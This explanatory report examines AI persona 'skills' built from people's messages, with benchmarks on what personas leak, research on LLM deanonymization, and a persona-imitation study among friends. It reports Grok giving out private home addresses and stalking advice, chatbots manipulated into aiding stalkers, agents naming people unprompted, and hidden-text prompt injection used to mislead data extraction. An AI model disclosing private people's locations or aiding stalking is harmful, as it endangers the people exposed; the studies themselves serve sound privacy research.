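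Some people have found comfort in these copies. Hou interviewed a 26-year-old student who used messages and voice recordings to build a persona of his father, who had died suddenly in 2021. The student cried as he told it about his university place, and he said it had helped him and his mother grieve. His father could not consent, but the son already had the messages and kept the conversation in the family. Under Nissenbaum's contextual integrity, this is much easier to defend than publishing an ex's messages as a skill for strangers.

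### The public gallery and its safeguards

On April 7 the project opened a gallery where people can list skills they have made. Early entries included one for Luo Xiang, a well-known law professor. By May 28 the gallery listed 215 skills from 165 contributors.

Zhou and colleagues say that responsible use requires explicit participation, limits on which records the operator collects and how long they are kept, and control over who has access. They want gallery listings to be opt-in, with a statement from the submitter, a review, a way to take skills down, and visible disclaimers on skills of public figures and relationships. They also want relationship skills to be private by default. These rules are sensible, but the report on the tool presents most of them as recommendations and does not test whether anyone follows them.

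"Opt-in" here also means that the operator chooses whether to publish. The project's current instructions for profiling someone else are to choose a type, add a description or records, and review the result. They don't include asking the subject. People who profile themselves get a five-minute interview and see the profile before the tool uses it. *Ensoul*, a similar tool, calls for a "user-authorized corpus" and warns that its output is not proof of consent or permission to impersonate anyone. This warning is clearer, but the user who authorizes the records may still not be the subject.

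A skill can remain online after the gallery removes its entry, because entries link to files on the contributors' own GitHub pages. Visitors can also read a published skill instead of questioning it, so an instruction in the file to keep a fact private would reveal the fact.

### Did the co-worker agree?

The human resources specialist in Shandong did agree, and found her copy "kind of fun", City News Service reports. The copy answered routine questions, drafted meeting invitations and made spreadsheets. According to Hou, it introduced itself as the digital avatar of a former employee. This is close to the best case, because she consented, the visitors were from the same company, and the copy was labelled. But the company built it partly from her chat logs, and her consent could not cover colleagues who may have written to her about sick leave, pay or complaints.

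Chinese lawyers distinguish between work that belongs to an employer and information that belongs to a person. Meng Zedong, a Beijing lawyer interviewed in *Digital avatars spark debates over human rights, ethics and job security* (Chen, 2026), said that companies own the designs and technical plans their employees produce, but may not train AI on employees' ways of thinking and communicating without their knowledge. Another lawyer, You Yunting, said in Caixin Global's *Chinese Firm Uses Employee Data to Build AI Worker* (2026) that companies can claim work products but need consent to train AI on personal chat logs, emails and behavioral data. A third, Fu Jian, warned that training on such data without proper consent could bring up to seven years in prison.

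This distinction closely but not exactly matches the one between the work file and the persona file. The most valuable part of a work file is the judgment an engineer has built up over years. Chen Tianhao, a scholar at Tsinghua University, told reporters that such tacit knowledge should in principle belong to the individual, but that China needs clearer rules. Running only the work file would therefore help with privacy but would not settle whether the company may use that file.

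Consent also means less when an employer asks for it. Wang Yegang, a law professor, told Chen Meiling that companies generally cannot require employees to train AI on their own skills. He added that people who have been copied can demand deletion, an apology and compensation. They must first discover the copying, though, and Caixin Global's *When Employees Leave Their AI Clones Carry On Working* (2026) reports that proving a company used a particular employee's data is extremely difficult. The article describes a former video editor who spends her evenings scrolling through advertisements to find and report her own cloned voice.

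### "Anti-distillation"

Some workers responded by making their documents less useful to copy. Within days of Colleague Skill's success, Deng Xiaoxian, an AI product manager with a law degree, released an "anti-distillation" skill. An employee whose company demands a written account of how they work can run the document through the tool before submitting it. The employee keeps the original and hands over a version that still looks professional but leaves out the expertise.

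Hou's newspaper, China Daily, tried the tool on advice about writing feature articles. The original advice was to open with a character in a specific scene and let dialogue, mannerisms or a decision reveal the broader theme. The tool turned this into the accurate but useless statement that an opening can take different forms, depending on the effect the writer wants.

According to Caixin Global, the tool attracted more than 4 million views. Another developer released "keep-a-hand.skill", which helps workers identify which of their abilities are hardest to replace, so they can hand over standard procedures and keep the rest to themselves.

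These tools protect workers' bargaining power rather than their privacy. Deng's tool removes the advice but would leave in a remark about the writer's divorce. It also works only on documents that employees hand over themselves, and a company that already has ten years of someone's chat messages does not need their cooperation. An employee who deliberately gives a colleague an empty handover document may cause problems for that colleague as well as for management.

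### The skill of Zhang Xuefeng

Zhang Xuefeng, a popular and outspoken adviser on university admissions, died on March 24, 2026, aged 41. A persona of him soon appeared on GitHub. *When workers become 'skills'* (Qian and Yu, 2026) reports that the persona's creator claimed to have distilled Zhang's way of thinking and speaking from books, interviews and other public material. Critics called it "cyber tomb raiding". According to an AI-written summary in the OECD's *Unauthorized AI Clone of Zhang Xuefeng Sparks Legal and Ethical Controversy* (2026), the developers did not have consent, and Zhang's company was investigating possible violations of copyright and personality rights.

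The persona probably revealed little private information, because it drew on Zhang's public statements. The bigger risk is to people who follow its advice. A family might choose a degree because of an answer Zhang never gave, and Qian and Yu point out that people copied this way usually cannot correct the copy's answers. Developers of several Zhang personas told a Chinese newspaper that theirs were only 50 to 60% accurate. It is not clear how they measured this, but even a rough figure that low should worry anyone using one to make decisions about university.

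A disclaimer would help if visitors kept seeing it. ClawHub's *Zhang Xuefeng Perspective (Local)* (2026), an automated review of one version of the skill, rated it "suspicious" because the skill spoke as Zhang in the first person and gave its disclaimer only once. The review also flagged the skill's claim about Zhang's death as unverified. Zhang had died, so such automated reviews are at best a first check.

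### A test with 50 invented people

None of these cases shows how much of a person ends up in a persona skill. In August 2026, Xiang and colleagues published AntiSkillBench, a test designed to measure this. They used invented people, so they knew the right answers and exposed nobody.

They wrote a profile for each of 50 people, covering four types of information:

- demographics: name, age, gender, race and birthplace
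- background: education, occupation, general experience and a short summary of the person
- personality: a description, and ratings on the "Big Five" traits that psychologists use, such as extraversion
- communication: nine aspects of writing style, such as tone, vocabulary and humor

For each person, a language model then wrote 50 questions they might ask an AI assistant: 30 general ones, ten about designing a tool and ten involving calculations. Each question became a dialogue with three user messages, making 2,500 dialogues and 7,500 user messages in all. One of the invented people, a Seattle-born critic of made-for-television films, asks for films with a gray Pacific Northwest mood to watch when she is homesick.

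Xiang and colleagues turned each person's dialogues into skills in three ways. "Direct" distillation has the model read everything and write the skill in one step. "Three-stage" distillation first lists the person's attributes, then derives rules of behavior from them, and then writes the skill. The "colleague" method adapts the part of Colleague Skill that writes the persona file, so the test does not cover the work file. The researchers ran all three methods with GPT 5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. With GPT 5.4, making all three skills for one person cost only about $4.26.

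### Three measures of what gets out

Someone who wants information about the subject might have the skill file, or might only be able to chat with an agent that uses it. Skill Coverage applies to the first situation. For each of 24 properties in the profile, GPT 5.4 acts as a judge and decides whether the file reflects it:

**Skill Coverage = properties reflected in the file ÷ properties checked**

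Field QA accuracy applies to the second. The researchers put a fixed list of questions to the agent, such as the subject's exact age, birthplace and highest level of education, and the judge compares the answers with the profile:

**Field QA accuracy = correct answers ÷ questions asked**

VocabGain measures whether the agent writes like the subject. For each person, the researchers list "markers", phrases of one to four words that the person would tend to use. They have a model write texts in situations where those phrases might come up. Software counts a marker as present if the text contains the phrase or something very close to it in meaning. The marker rate is the number of matches divided by the number of possible matches. With 10 texts and 20 markers there are 200 possible matches, so 60 matches give a rate of 0.30.

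The model writes under three conditions: with the skill (rate *S*), with no information about the person (rate *N*), and with the full profile (rate *F*). VocabGain is the share of the gap between no information and full information that the skill closes:

**VocabGain = (S − N) ÷ (F − N)**

If the rates are 0.30 with the skill, 0.10 without it and 0.60 with the full profile, VocabGain is (0.30 − 0.10) ÷ (0.60 − 0.10) = 0.20 ÷ 0.50 = 0.40, or 40%. A score of zero means the skill made no difference, and a negative score means the text sounded less like the subject with the skill than without it. The measure counts phrases, so a high score does not prove the text would fool anyone who knows the subject.

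### What the skills revealed

The skills contained much more about how people write than about who they are. These are the results for GPT 5.4 with three-stage distillation, the combination with the highest overall coverage:

| Type of information | Skill Coverage | Field QA accuracy | VocabGain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 19.2% | 32.6% | 22.3% |
| Background | 62.5% | 49.1% | 37.1% |
| Personality | 69.0% | 48.1% | 17.6% |
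| Communication | 92.0% | 75.9% | 87.7% |
| Overall | 66.2% | 56.0% | 31.3% |

The overall coverage of 66.2% means a typical file reflected about 16 of the 24 properties. Nine of the 24 are aspects of writing style, which pulls the figure up. A typical file reflected about one of the five demographic facts. The film critic's skill, for example, describes her as likely in her thirties and as someone who may mention Seattle, but it omits her gender and current city because the dialogues did not support them.

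The other combinations gave broadly similar totals, with overall coverage from 55.2% to 65.3% and correct answers from 43.2% to 54.2%. The colleague method with GPT 5.4 had the lowest coverage, mainly because its files reflected only 20.5% of background information. It still captured 88.0% of communication style, so its lower total is little reassurance about the risk of forged messages.

Withholding most of the records did not help much. In a smaller test with five of the invented people, skills made from a tenth of the dialogues (five dialogues, with 15 messages from the user) had 50.0% coverage, compared with 63.3% for skills made from all the dialogues.

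However, the dialogues were unusually revealing. Xiang and colleagues told the model that wrote the questions to use the person's catchphrases and to reflect each characteristic in at least five of that person's 50 questions, without stating it outright. The film critic, for example, begins many messages with "What's interesting is" or "The problem is". The coverage score of 92.0% for communication therefore partly shows that one model can detect habits that another model put there, and real people's habits are probably less obvious.

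For plain facts, the test may err in the other direction. Real work messages state many things outright, in email signatures, birthday greetings and notes about a doctor's appointment. Co-workers also already know each other's names, jobs and manner of speaking, so most of the 24 properties would not be secret in an office. The list omits the facts that could really hurt someone, such as an illness, a job search or what they think of their manager, and it includes nothing about third parties. AntiSkillBench is better evidence of how recognizable a person is in a skill than of how much damage the skill could do.

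### Were the answers guesses?

A more basic problem with Field QA is that a model can get some answers right without the skill. For instance, one question is about the subject's approximate life stage, and "mid-career" would fit many working adults. Xiang and colleagues did not test a model without the skill on these questions, so the results cannot be corrected for lucky guesses. VocabGain includes this comparison, which makes its results for communication more convincing.

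With direct distillation, GPT 5.4's files reflected only 2.4% of demographic facts, but agents using those files answered 29.4% of demographic questions correctly. The agents were either guessing or picking up hints that the judge had not counted, such as a fondness for rainy Seattle dramas.

Some correct answers probably came from hints in the messages and others from guessing. When the researchers rewrote the messages to remove personal details, correct answers with direct distillation fell from 29.4% to 9.9%. Guesses unrelated to the messages should not have fallen that far, so many of the original correct answers probably came from hints. With three-stage distillation, the same rewriting cut demographic coverage from 19.2% to 2.4%, but correct answers barely changed, from 32.6% to 31.6%, which looks more like guessing. The overall figure of 56.0% is therefore best read as an upper limit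 on what the skill revealed in answer to these questions, and the true figure could be well below it.

### Three defenses, and where each fails

Xiang and colleagues also tested three ways for people to protect themselves. The first rewrites each message before it enters the conversation, keeping the request but removing personal details and turns of phrase. For example, if a student asking about jobs mentions a master's degree and an internship, the rewritten message would describe them only as someone with experience coordinating projects. Deng's tool does almost the reverse, since it removes the expertise and leaves in the personal details.

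The second defense adds false facts. After a conversation ends, software appends a message in which the same student claims to be a field engineer in the petrochemical industry on the Gulf Coast. The false details are consistent from one conversation to the next, so the model may build its skill around the wrong person. With GPT 5.4 and three-stage distillation, the two defenses changed the overall scores as follows:

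| Defense | Skill Coverage | Field QA accuracy | VocabGain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2% | 56.0% | 31.3% |
| Rewriting messages | 51.7% | 47.5% | 9.7% |
| Adding false facts | 59.0% | 53.4% | 35.1% |

Rewriting works well against imitation of style. VocabGain for communication fell from 87.7% to −1.9%, so the skill no longer helped the agent sound like the subject. But personality coverage dropped only from 69.0% to 66.3%, because what people ask about reveals their character even in neutral wording. Rewriting was also less effective against the colleague method, where VocabGain for communication fell only from 42.0% to 27.2%. In practice, few people would want software to remove their personal style from every message they send to friends.

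False facts had less effect, and with three-stage distillation the agents' writing moved slightly closer to the subject's. The defense worked best on demographic questions with direct distillation, where correct answers fell from 29.4% to 10.6%. Even when the defense succeeds, the persona gives visitors false information about a real person. Filling a work chat with invented facts would also confuse the colleagues who read it.

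In the third defense, the user adopts a traceable habit so that they can later show that someone used their messages. Whenever they ask the assistant to check a number, they add a short remark about their mood in brackets, such as "(deadline brain today)". If a persona does the same, it probably learned the habit from those messages. This doesn't stop the copying, but it could help with the problem of proof that Caixin Global describes.

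With GPT 5.4 and three-stage distillation, the judge found the planted habit in 98.0% of the skill files. When agents using those skills asked for a number to be checked, they added the remark 82.6% of the time. With the colleague method, the habit survived in only 40.0% of the files and never appeared in conversation. Xiang and colleagues think this method turned the habit into a general trait of checking things carefully. The result depends heavily on the model, since with Claude Haiku 4.5 the same method kept the habit in 94.0% of the files. A former employee who could chat with the company's copy but not open its skill file might see no sign of the habit.

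All three defenses change the messages before anyone makes a skill from them, so they do not help someone whose messages are already in a company's archive or on an ex's phone. Xiang and colleagues did not test measures an operator could take later, such as deleting personal lines from the finished file, running the work skill alone or having the agent decline personal questions.

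## What AI can work out about a person from public posts

AntiSkillBench measured what persona skills reveal about invented people. Other researchers have run language models on posts by real people, and the models often infer facts that the writers never stated. They can sometimes also identify the person behind an anonymous account. A visitor can use such inferences to get more out of a persona than its records contain, and an operator can use them to find more records.

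Owen, an invented example, posts on a football forum under a made-up name. He once calls a bread roll a "barm", a word from north-west England. He also complains that his tram is always full before it crosses the river. In June he mentions that rain drove his daughter's school fair indoors on the day of a cup final. Millions of people might use the word and tens of thousands might ride the tram, but perhaps only one school near the line held a fair that day. By combining these details, an AI could guess Owen's neighborhood even though he never names it. The guess could still be wrong, for example if his daughter lives with her mother across town.

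### Guessing facts from comments

In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues ran the first comprehensive test of how well language models can infer personal facts from what people write. They gave nine models the comments from 520 Reddit profiles and asked for eight facts about each writer, including age, location, occupation and income. The models' first guess was right up to about 85% of the time, and they cost about a hundredth as much as human readers. One writer had complained about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work. GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers use that maneuver.

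The researchers read the Reddit profiles themselves and wrote down what they could tell about the users, sometimes with the help of a search engine. They did not ask the users for the right answers, so the 85% measures how often a model agreed with careful human readers, who may have made mistakes. The researchers also chose forums where people were likely to reveal personal details.

Broad facts are easier to guess than narrow ones. In *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics* (2026), four models guessed people's occupations from 50 tweets per person, and their accuracy fell when the job categories became finer. A simple count of right answers doesn't show this difference, because a correct city and a correct street count equally.

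Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *What Your Posts Reveal*, designed a score that takes it into account. Each fact has a sensitivity *s* from 1 to 5, and each guess gets a mark *g* from 0 (wrong) to 1 (right and fully specific):

**Privacy Exposure Score = sum of (*g* × *s*) ÷ sum of *s***

If a model guesses a hobby exactly (*g* = 1, *s* = 1) but gets only the city of a home address (*g* = 0.4, *s* = 5), its score is (1 × 1 + 0.4 × 5) ÷ (1 + 5) = 0.5, even though both guesses are correct.

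Peng and colleagues invented 50 social media users with ten posts each, including photos, and modeled the clues on patterns in 318 real accounts. Their system keeps a list of uncertain guesses and revisits them when a later post adds evidence. It got 71% of the facts exposed by the posts at least roughly right and scored 0.55, against 63% and 0.44 for an ordinary AI agent with the same search and map tools. Its lead was largest on facts that required clues from several posts, where it scored 0.56 against 0.39. These facts were 63% of all the exposed facts, but the researchers planted the clues themselves, so that share does not measure how common such facts are in real accounts.

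### Linking an anonymous account to a person

The strongest experiment on identifying people is Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. Its results depend on two measures, precision and recall:

**Precision = correct names ÷ names given**

**Recall = correct names ÷ people who could have been named**

Suppose a program tries to match 100 anonymous accounts to their owners, who are all in a directory. It names an owner for only 50 accounts and gets 45 right. Its precision is 45 ÷ 50 = 90%, and its recall is 45 ÷ 100 = 45%. If it answers only when it is more confident, precision usually rises and recall falls. Someone who wants to expose one particular person cares about precision, because a wrong answer would lead them to target the wrong person.

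In the simplest test, Lermen and colleagues started with 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. A model summarized each user's comments and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. An AI agent with web search then tried to identify each user from the summary. It named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, for a recall of 67% and a precision of 90%. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

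The agent did worse on Reddit users who had posted in a career forum. It named nine of 36 correctly and one wrongly. Many of these users had discussed software engineering in general terms, without mentioning employers or projects.

These people had all identified themselves online before the researchers hid their names. For a more realistic test, the team used interviews that the AI company Anthropic had published with the scientists' identities partly removed. Of the 33 scientists who had described their past research, the agent appeared to identify nine correctly and two wrongly. It refused or gave no answer for the other 22. The researchers had to judge the matches by hand, so the number of correct identifications is uncertain.

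### Finding the account that belongs to a known person

Lermen and colleagues also searched in the other direction, starting from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looking for matches among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. This is closer to what a persona's operator might want, because they already know the subject's name and are looking for more traces of that person online.

The method has four stages:

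- Extract: a model turns each account's comments into a short biography.
- Search: software compares the biographies by meaning and picks the 100 accounts most like the LinkedIn profile.
- Reason: one model chooses the likeliest account or none, and a stronger model checks the choice.
- Calibrate: the system gives an answer only if the stronger model's confidence is above a set level.

For comparison, the team adapted an older method that had linked anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews. The adapted version compares fixed lists of attributes, such as employers and programming languages, and gives more weight to rare ones.

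| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Older matching method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extract and search | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| All four stages | 54.2% | 45.1% |

The reasoning stage helps most when mistakes must be rare. Recall falls slowly as the pool of accounts grows. At 90% precision, it fell from 68% with 1,000 accounts to 55% with 89,000, and the researchers project about 45% for a million.

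A person's posts are much easier to link when they have written more. In another test, the team tried to match people's comments in Reddit's main film forum with their comments in smaller film forums, using only their opinions of films. At 90% precision, recall was 3.1% for people who had discussed one film in both places and 48.1% for those who had discussed ten or more.

If an operator found a subject's anonymous account and added its posts to the persona, the persona could repeat under the subject's real name what they had said only anonymously. For someone who had asked a forum about an illness or a violent partner, this could be worse than having any of their work messages revealed.

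### How far the results carry over

People who link their accounts to LinkedIn probably reveal more about themselves than people who want to stay anonymous, so Lermen and colleagues accept that the recall they measured may be higher than it would be for ordinary users. They argue that wrong guesses should be no more common in real life, because a careful system can decline to answer.

But the LinkedIn test also assumed that everyone had an account in the pool. In real life, the person may never have used the site, and any account the system picks will then be wrong. The researchers give a formula for this. Let π be the share of searches in which the person does have an account, *T* the share of those that find it, and *W* the share that pick the wrong one. *F* is the share of the remaining searches that name an account anyway:

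**Precision = π*T* ÷ (π*T* + π*W* + (1 − π)*F*)**

For a system with *T* = 50%, *W* = 5% and *F* = 1%, precision is 0.50 ÷ 0.55, or 91%, if everyone has an account. If only one person in 100 has one, precision falls to 0.005 ÷ (0.005 + 0.0005 + 0.0099), or about 32%, so about two-thirds of the matches it reports are wrong.

The operator can restore precision by accepting only matches with higher confidence, but will then find fewer people. In a simulation by Lermen and colleagues using Reddit accounts, recall at 90% precision was still about 9% when only one search in 10,000 had a true match. That is a small share, but anyone who can search for thousands of names would still find some people.

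### Newer models, and attempts to stop them

Newer models no longer need a custom system to identify people. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested models released as recently as July 2026 on 822 invented interviews, each based on public information about a real person who had taken questions on Reddit. The models had to identify each interviewee and could search the web. The five best setups each identified about 48% of the people. Two of the five used models that anyone can download and run, so a company's safeguards would not necessarily apply.

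Three models named between 15% and 28% of the people without web search, using only what they had learned in training. A persona with no internet access may therefore still use facts about its subject that the operator never supplied.

The models can also identify people without being asked. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* that AI agents sometimes linked records to individuals during harmless tasks. An operator who asks a model to summarize a set of messages might get back a name the subject had deliberately left out.

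Wen and Li tested several defenses on 143 interviews for which at least one model had named the right person. Without a defense, the models did so 75% of the time on average. Masking names and places with standard software reduced this only to 62%, because most of the clues were in ordinary phrases about jobs and projects. Replacing true details with plausible false ones reduced it to 34%, although some models treated the resulting contradictions as transcription errors.

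An instruction not to identify anyone worked best, reducing the average to 22%. But when a model withheld the name, the name had already turned up in its searches 37% of the time, and the answer still described the person 58% of the time, often with details such as job and institution. If an operator relies on such an instruction, the persona may never name the subject's employer but still describe it well enough for anyone to find.

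Lermen and colleagues suggest that websites limit bulk downloads and that AI companies monitor for attempts to identify people. They doubt the companies can block such attempts, because each step looks like ordinary summarizing, searching or ranking.

### Collecting facts that are already written down

A scammer or stalker often doesn't need to infer a person's email address or phone number, because it is already on a web page. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-based Personal Information Extraction and Countermeasures*, tested how well ten models extract such details from personal pages and other documents. On 100 invented web pages, GPT-4 correctly extracted every email address and 98% of the phone numbers. The models were less accurate with work history and education, which people describe in many different ways.

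The same researchers tested ways for people to protect their pages. Common tricks include writing "AT" instead of the @ sign or showing an email address as an image. A new method, which adds text that human visitors cannot see and that instructs a model to report false details, worked better. Attackers who tried known ways of ignoring hidden instructions had limited success.

This defense may be weaker now, because the tested models are several generations old and AI companies have worked to make newer ones resist hidden instructions. It also requires control of the page. A professor can add hidden text to a personal website, but not to a friend's post or the site of a data broker (a company that collects and sells people's details).

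### Asking a general chatbot about a private person

A chatbot may reveal a person's address even without a persona. *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People* (Harrison Dupré, December 2025) describes a test of xAI's chatbot, Grok. Reporters gave it the names of 33 people who were not public figures and asked for their addresses. It returned the correct current home address for ten of them, an old address for seven and a work address for four. It often added unrequested phone numbers and names of relatives. It flatly declined only once. In about a dozen cases it gave details of other people, often with similar names.

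ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude declined comparable requests, citing privacy. xAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. Its terms of service prohibit using Grok to violate someone's privacy. In *Grok AI Chatbot Exposes Sensitive Personal Data of Individuals* (2025), the OECD's incident monitor classed the disclosures as harm that had already happened. EPIC, an American privacy organization, pointed out that Grok's answers cited a data broker as the source of some of the addresses.

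The refusals by other chatbots show that a provider can block the simplest requests, but they are weaker evidence that it can stop determined users. Mehrotra (2026), in *AI chatbots are falling prey to manipulative prompts that could help stalkers*, reports that manipulative wording can get chatbots to give help a stalker could use to spy on a victim.

Chatbots can also expose people by mistake. According to Monitor's *Klepetalniki razkrivajo zasebne telefonske številke*, a Slovenian version of an MIT Technology Review article, strangers looking for a lawyer or a locksmith phoned one man for about a month. Google's AI had reportedly given them his number. A rule against looking up named people would not have protected him, because the callers had never heard of him.

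Some products suggest questions to ask about people. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Mother Horrified When Meta's AI Scours Instagram and Facebook for Invasive Information* that when Kalie Robins shared a video of herself and her daughter singing, Meta AI began prompting her to look into information about her own family. If strangers who watched such a video got similar prompts, they could end up looking into a family they had not been curious about.

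A general chatbot covers far more people than a persona, since a visitor can ask about anyone by name without someone first building a persona of them. It may also link to its sources, which gives the visitor some chance of checking the answer. A persona covers only one person but may contain private messages that no search engine can reach.

Chatbots and personas also differ in who sets their rules. A chatbot company can set one policy for everyone, as the makers of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude appear to have done for home addresses, but a persona's operator writes its instructions. A question such as "What time do you get home?" also looks harmless in a conversation with a character, so a safeguard that checks for requests about named private people could easily miss it.

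### "It was already public"

Harrison Dupré raises the objection, in response to complaints about Grok, that it may only be repeating what people-search databases already contain, and that these databases generally do not break US federal privacy law. Someone who wanted an address could already find it without a chatbot. People also have good reasons to look others up, such as checking a landlord or finding a lost relative.

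The objection is convincing for facts that people publish for everyone to use. A persona that gives out the office phone number on a professor's own website does little harm. The objection is less convincing for a home address in a broker's database, because the person who lives at that address did not publish it and may not know the broker has it.

Public information exposes a person less when it takes a week to find than when it takes a minute. Lermen and colleagues point out that a skilled investigator could use the same clues as their system. Most people were safe because nobody would spend hours investigating them. An attempt now costs a few dollars, which a jealous acquaintance can afford, as can a scammer with a list of thousands of names.

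The objection that the information is already public mostly fails for inferred facts. Owen published a word, a complaint about a tram and a remark about a school fair, but he did not publish his neighborhood. Likewise, someone who posts under two names has not published the connection between them. Calling these facts public makes people responsible for every conclusion anyone could draw from their posts, even with tools that did not exist when they posted, and hardly anyone could post on those terms.

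Some of the conclusions are also false, so they were never public information about anyone. When Wen and Li's models had the right name in their search results but gave a different answer, they named a specific wrong person in 82% of cases.

The fact that AI can infer personal details from public posts doesn't mean the law should ban inference. Journalists use it to expose fraud, and people do it whenever they read a profile. A rule about what a product discloses would be easier to apply. For example, a persona or chatbot could decline to give a private person's home address or daily routine, whether it found the information on a page or inferred it.

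### Is questioning a persona like stalking?

One of Owen's former colleagues could question a persona of him every night for three months, asking when he gets home, whom he is seeing and what he is afraid of. If the colleague sat outside Owen's house every night to learn the same things, most people would call it stalking. The questioning is also persistent and one-sided, and it builds up a picture of Owen's life that he has not agreed to share. Owen may be even less likely to notice it, because the colleague doesn't have to be near his house.

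The comparison with stalking is weaker in other ways. A stalker's victim typically knows that someone is following or contacting them, and fear is a large part of the harm. Owen can't fear questions he doesn't know about, although he might be badly shaken if he learned of them later. The persona also can't watch his house, so unless the operator keeps adding new records, it can reveal his old habits and the model's guesses but not his current location.

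Repeated visits to a persona are, on their own, a poor sign of bad intent. A student may question a professor's persona every evening before an exam, and a widow may talk to a persona of her husband for years. The cyberstalking law used against Florence might not cover a visitor who only asks questions, because it requires intent to harass or intimidate.

The content of a visitor's questions is more revealing. A single question about when Owen's daughter walks home alone is more alarming than any number of harmless questions about his opinions on football. Questions that help someone plan to approach him are the most dangerous. In a follow-up test, Harrison Dupré found that Grok would help with this too, giving detailed advice on stalking and suggesting hotels where a user could "surprise" a celebrity.

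## The Personal Imitation Game: can a persona pass for the person?

Florence's chatbots gave away a woman's address without needing to sound like her. Fooling people who know the person being imitated is harder, because they may notice when a message sounds wrong. In *Who are you?*, published in November 2026, Muhammad Rizky Wellyanto and colleagues at the University of Illinois asked a researcher's friends to tell him apart from a persona built from ten years of his messages.

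### A game for three friends

The Personal Imitation Game adapts Alan Turing's 1950 Imitation Game, in which a judge exchanges written messages with two hidden players and tries to work out which is which. In the personal version, one player is the subject, who chats naturally, and the other is an impersonator pretending to be them. The judge, subject and impersonator all know one another. The judge sees the players only as "X" and "Y" and has ten minutes to decide which is the subject.

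The players discuss an imaginary emergency, such as getting a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper or stopping a runaway train. If the judge guesses right, the judge and the subject get $5 each. If not, the impersonator gets $10.

Wellyanto and colleagues first ran the game with people only. Ten groups of three friends, all students, played three rounds each, so that everyone took every role once. The judges were right in 17 of the 30 rounds, or 57%, when guessing would give about 50%. The study therefore could not show that people can tell a friend from another friend impersonating them. Judges who chose wrongly were still 72% confident on average, compared with 86% for those who chose correctly.

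### Ten years of one man's messages

The persona imitated the paper's lead author. He collected 434,085 messages from 2013 to 2024, from six services including Facebook Messenger, iMessage and Tinder. He also took a 120-question personality test, described his writing habits and wrote a 2,400-word autobiography. The autobiography supplied basic facts that people rarely mention in chats. The description of his writing covered habits such as using "ok2", Indonesian slang that the model had treated as a typo.

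The persona used retrieval, without fine-tuning. For each new message in the game, software searched the archive for the 50 excerpts closest in meaning to the current chat and put them in a prompt with the autobiography, the test scores and the description of his writing. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, generated a reply for about four cents. The prompt instructed the model to imitate the man and not to invent facts about him, but it did not mention a judge, a rival or any deception. The software delayed each reply to about 25 seconds, close to the typical human pace.

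An impostor could copy most of this. The personality scores seemed to help least, and a model could probably describe someone's writing habits from their messages. The autobiography would be harder to replace without the subject's help.

### Seven of ten, and thirteen of twenty

The trial involved 20 of the author's friends and colleagues, in pairs. The researchers told them only afterwards that an AI had been playing. In the first round, the persona took the author's place, one participant impersonated the author and the other judged. The second round had only human players, to keep up the deception. In the third, each participant separately judged between the real author and the persona, believing that the persona was the other participant.

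| Subject's place | Impersonator | Judge chose the player in the subject's place | Plausible range (95% interval) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | Friend | 17 of 30 (57%) | 39–73% | 0.58 |
| Persona | Friend | 7 of 10 (70%) | 40–89% | 0.34 |
| Author | Persona | 13 of 20 (65%) | 43–82% | 0.26 |

Judges chose the persona over the author's friends in seven of ten rounds, and the author over the persona in 13 of 20. Neither result is clearly different from guessing. If every judge had flipped a coin, a split at least as lopsided as seven of ten, in either direction, would occur 34% of the time. Researchers usually look for this probability, called the p-value, to be below 0.05, which would have required at least nine of ten or 15 of 20.

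This does not show that the persona was as convincing as the author. If his friends could really pick him out 65% of the time, a trial with 20 rounds would produce a p-value below 0.05 only about one time in four. The result is compatible with friends choosing him anywhere from 43% of the time, which would make the persona more convincing than he was, to 82%, which would make it a poor imitation. Estimating the rate to within five percentage points would take nearly 400 rounds.

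The seven wins in the first round have the same weakness, and even without it, beating a friend's imitation would not mean the persona matched the author. The first and third rounds are also hard to compare, because by the third every judge had read the persona's messages and half had spent a round impersonating the author. The author was also answering two chats at once, while a separate copy of the persona handled each one.

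The trial also did not test the persona without the archive, so it is unclear how much the ten years of messages helped. It covered only one man, and his own team built the persona and recruited his friends as judges. Current models are much stronger than Gemini 1.5 Pro and might well do better.

### What gave the persona away

In the games between people, most groups judged by word choice, typing habits such as typos and emojis, and how organized and outgoing the player seemed. The persona reproduced some of these traits but overdid them. One judge complained of "the overuse of emojis". Another noticed three messages that began "Yo bruh" and had the same format. A third knew that the author often saves "let's gooooo" for the end of a conversation, but the persona used it much too early.

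The persona was also too agreeable. One friend called the other player incompetent and got no reaction, although the real author would have pushed back. This may be partly because the prompt instructed the model to stay on topic. Six participants also noticed repetition, even though the prompt instructed the model not to repeat itself.

At the end of the session, researchers asked the 20 participants whether they had ever suspected that a player was an AI. Six said yes, but the question itself may have prompted some of those answers.

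### The questions nobody could ask

The rules barred personal questions unrelated to the topic, and breaking this rule meant losing the round's prize. A question like "What did I give you for your birthday last year?" would have settled most rounds immediately, so the ban makes sense in a study of how people recognize each other's manner. But the ban also removes the check that people naturally use when a friend's message seems odd.

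Shared memories still helped judges identify the author. One judge recognized him because he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been to a bachelor party. The persona had access to the same conversation but did not follow up on the reference. In another game, it mentioned the Temple of Dendur, an Egyptian temple in a New York museum, and a judge wondered whether the author had ever been to New York.

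The game therefore probably overstates how well the persona would fool a friend who asks questions, but it may understate how well it would fool one who doesn't. The judges knew that one of the two players was an impostor and could compare them, while someone who gets an ordinary text that seems to come from a friend has no such warning and no real friend in the same chat for comparison.

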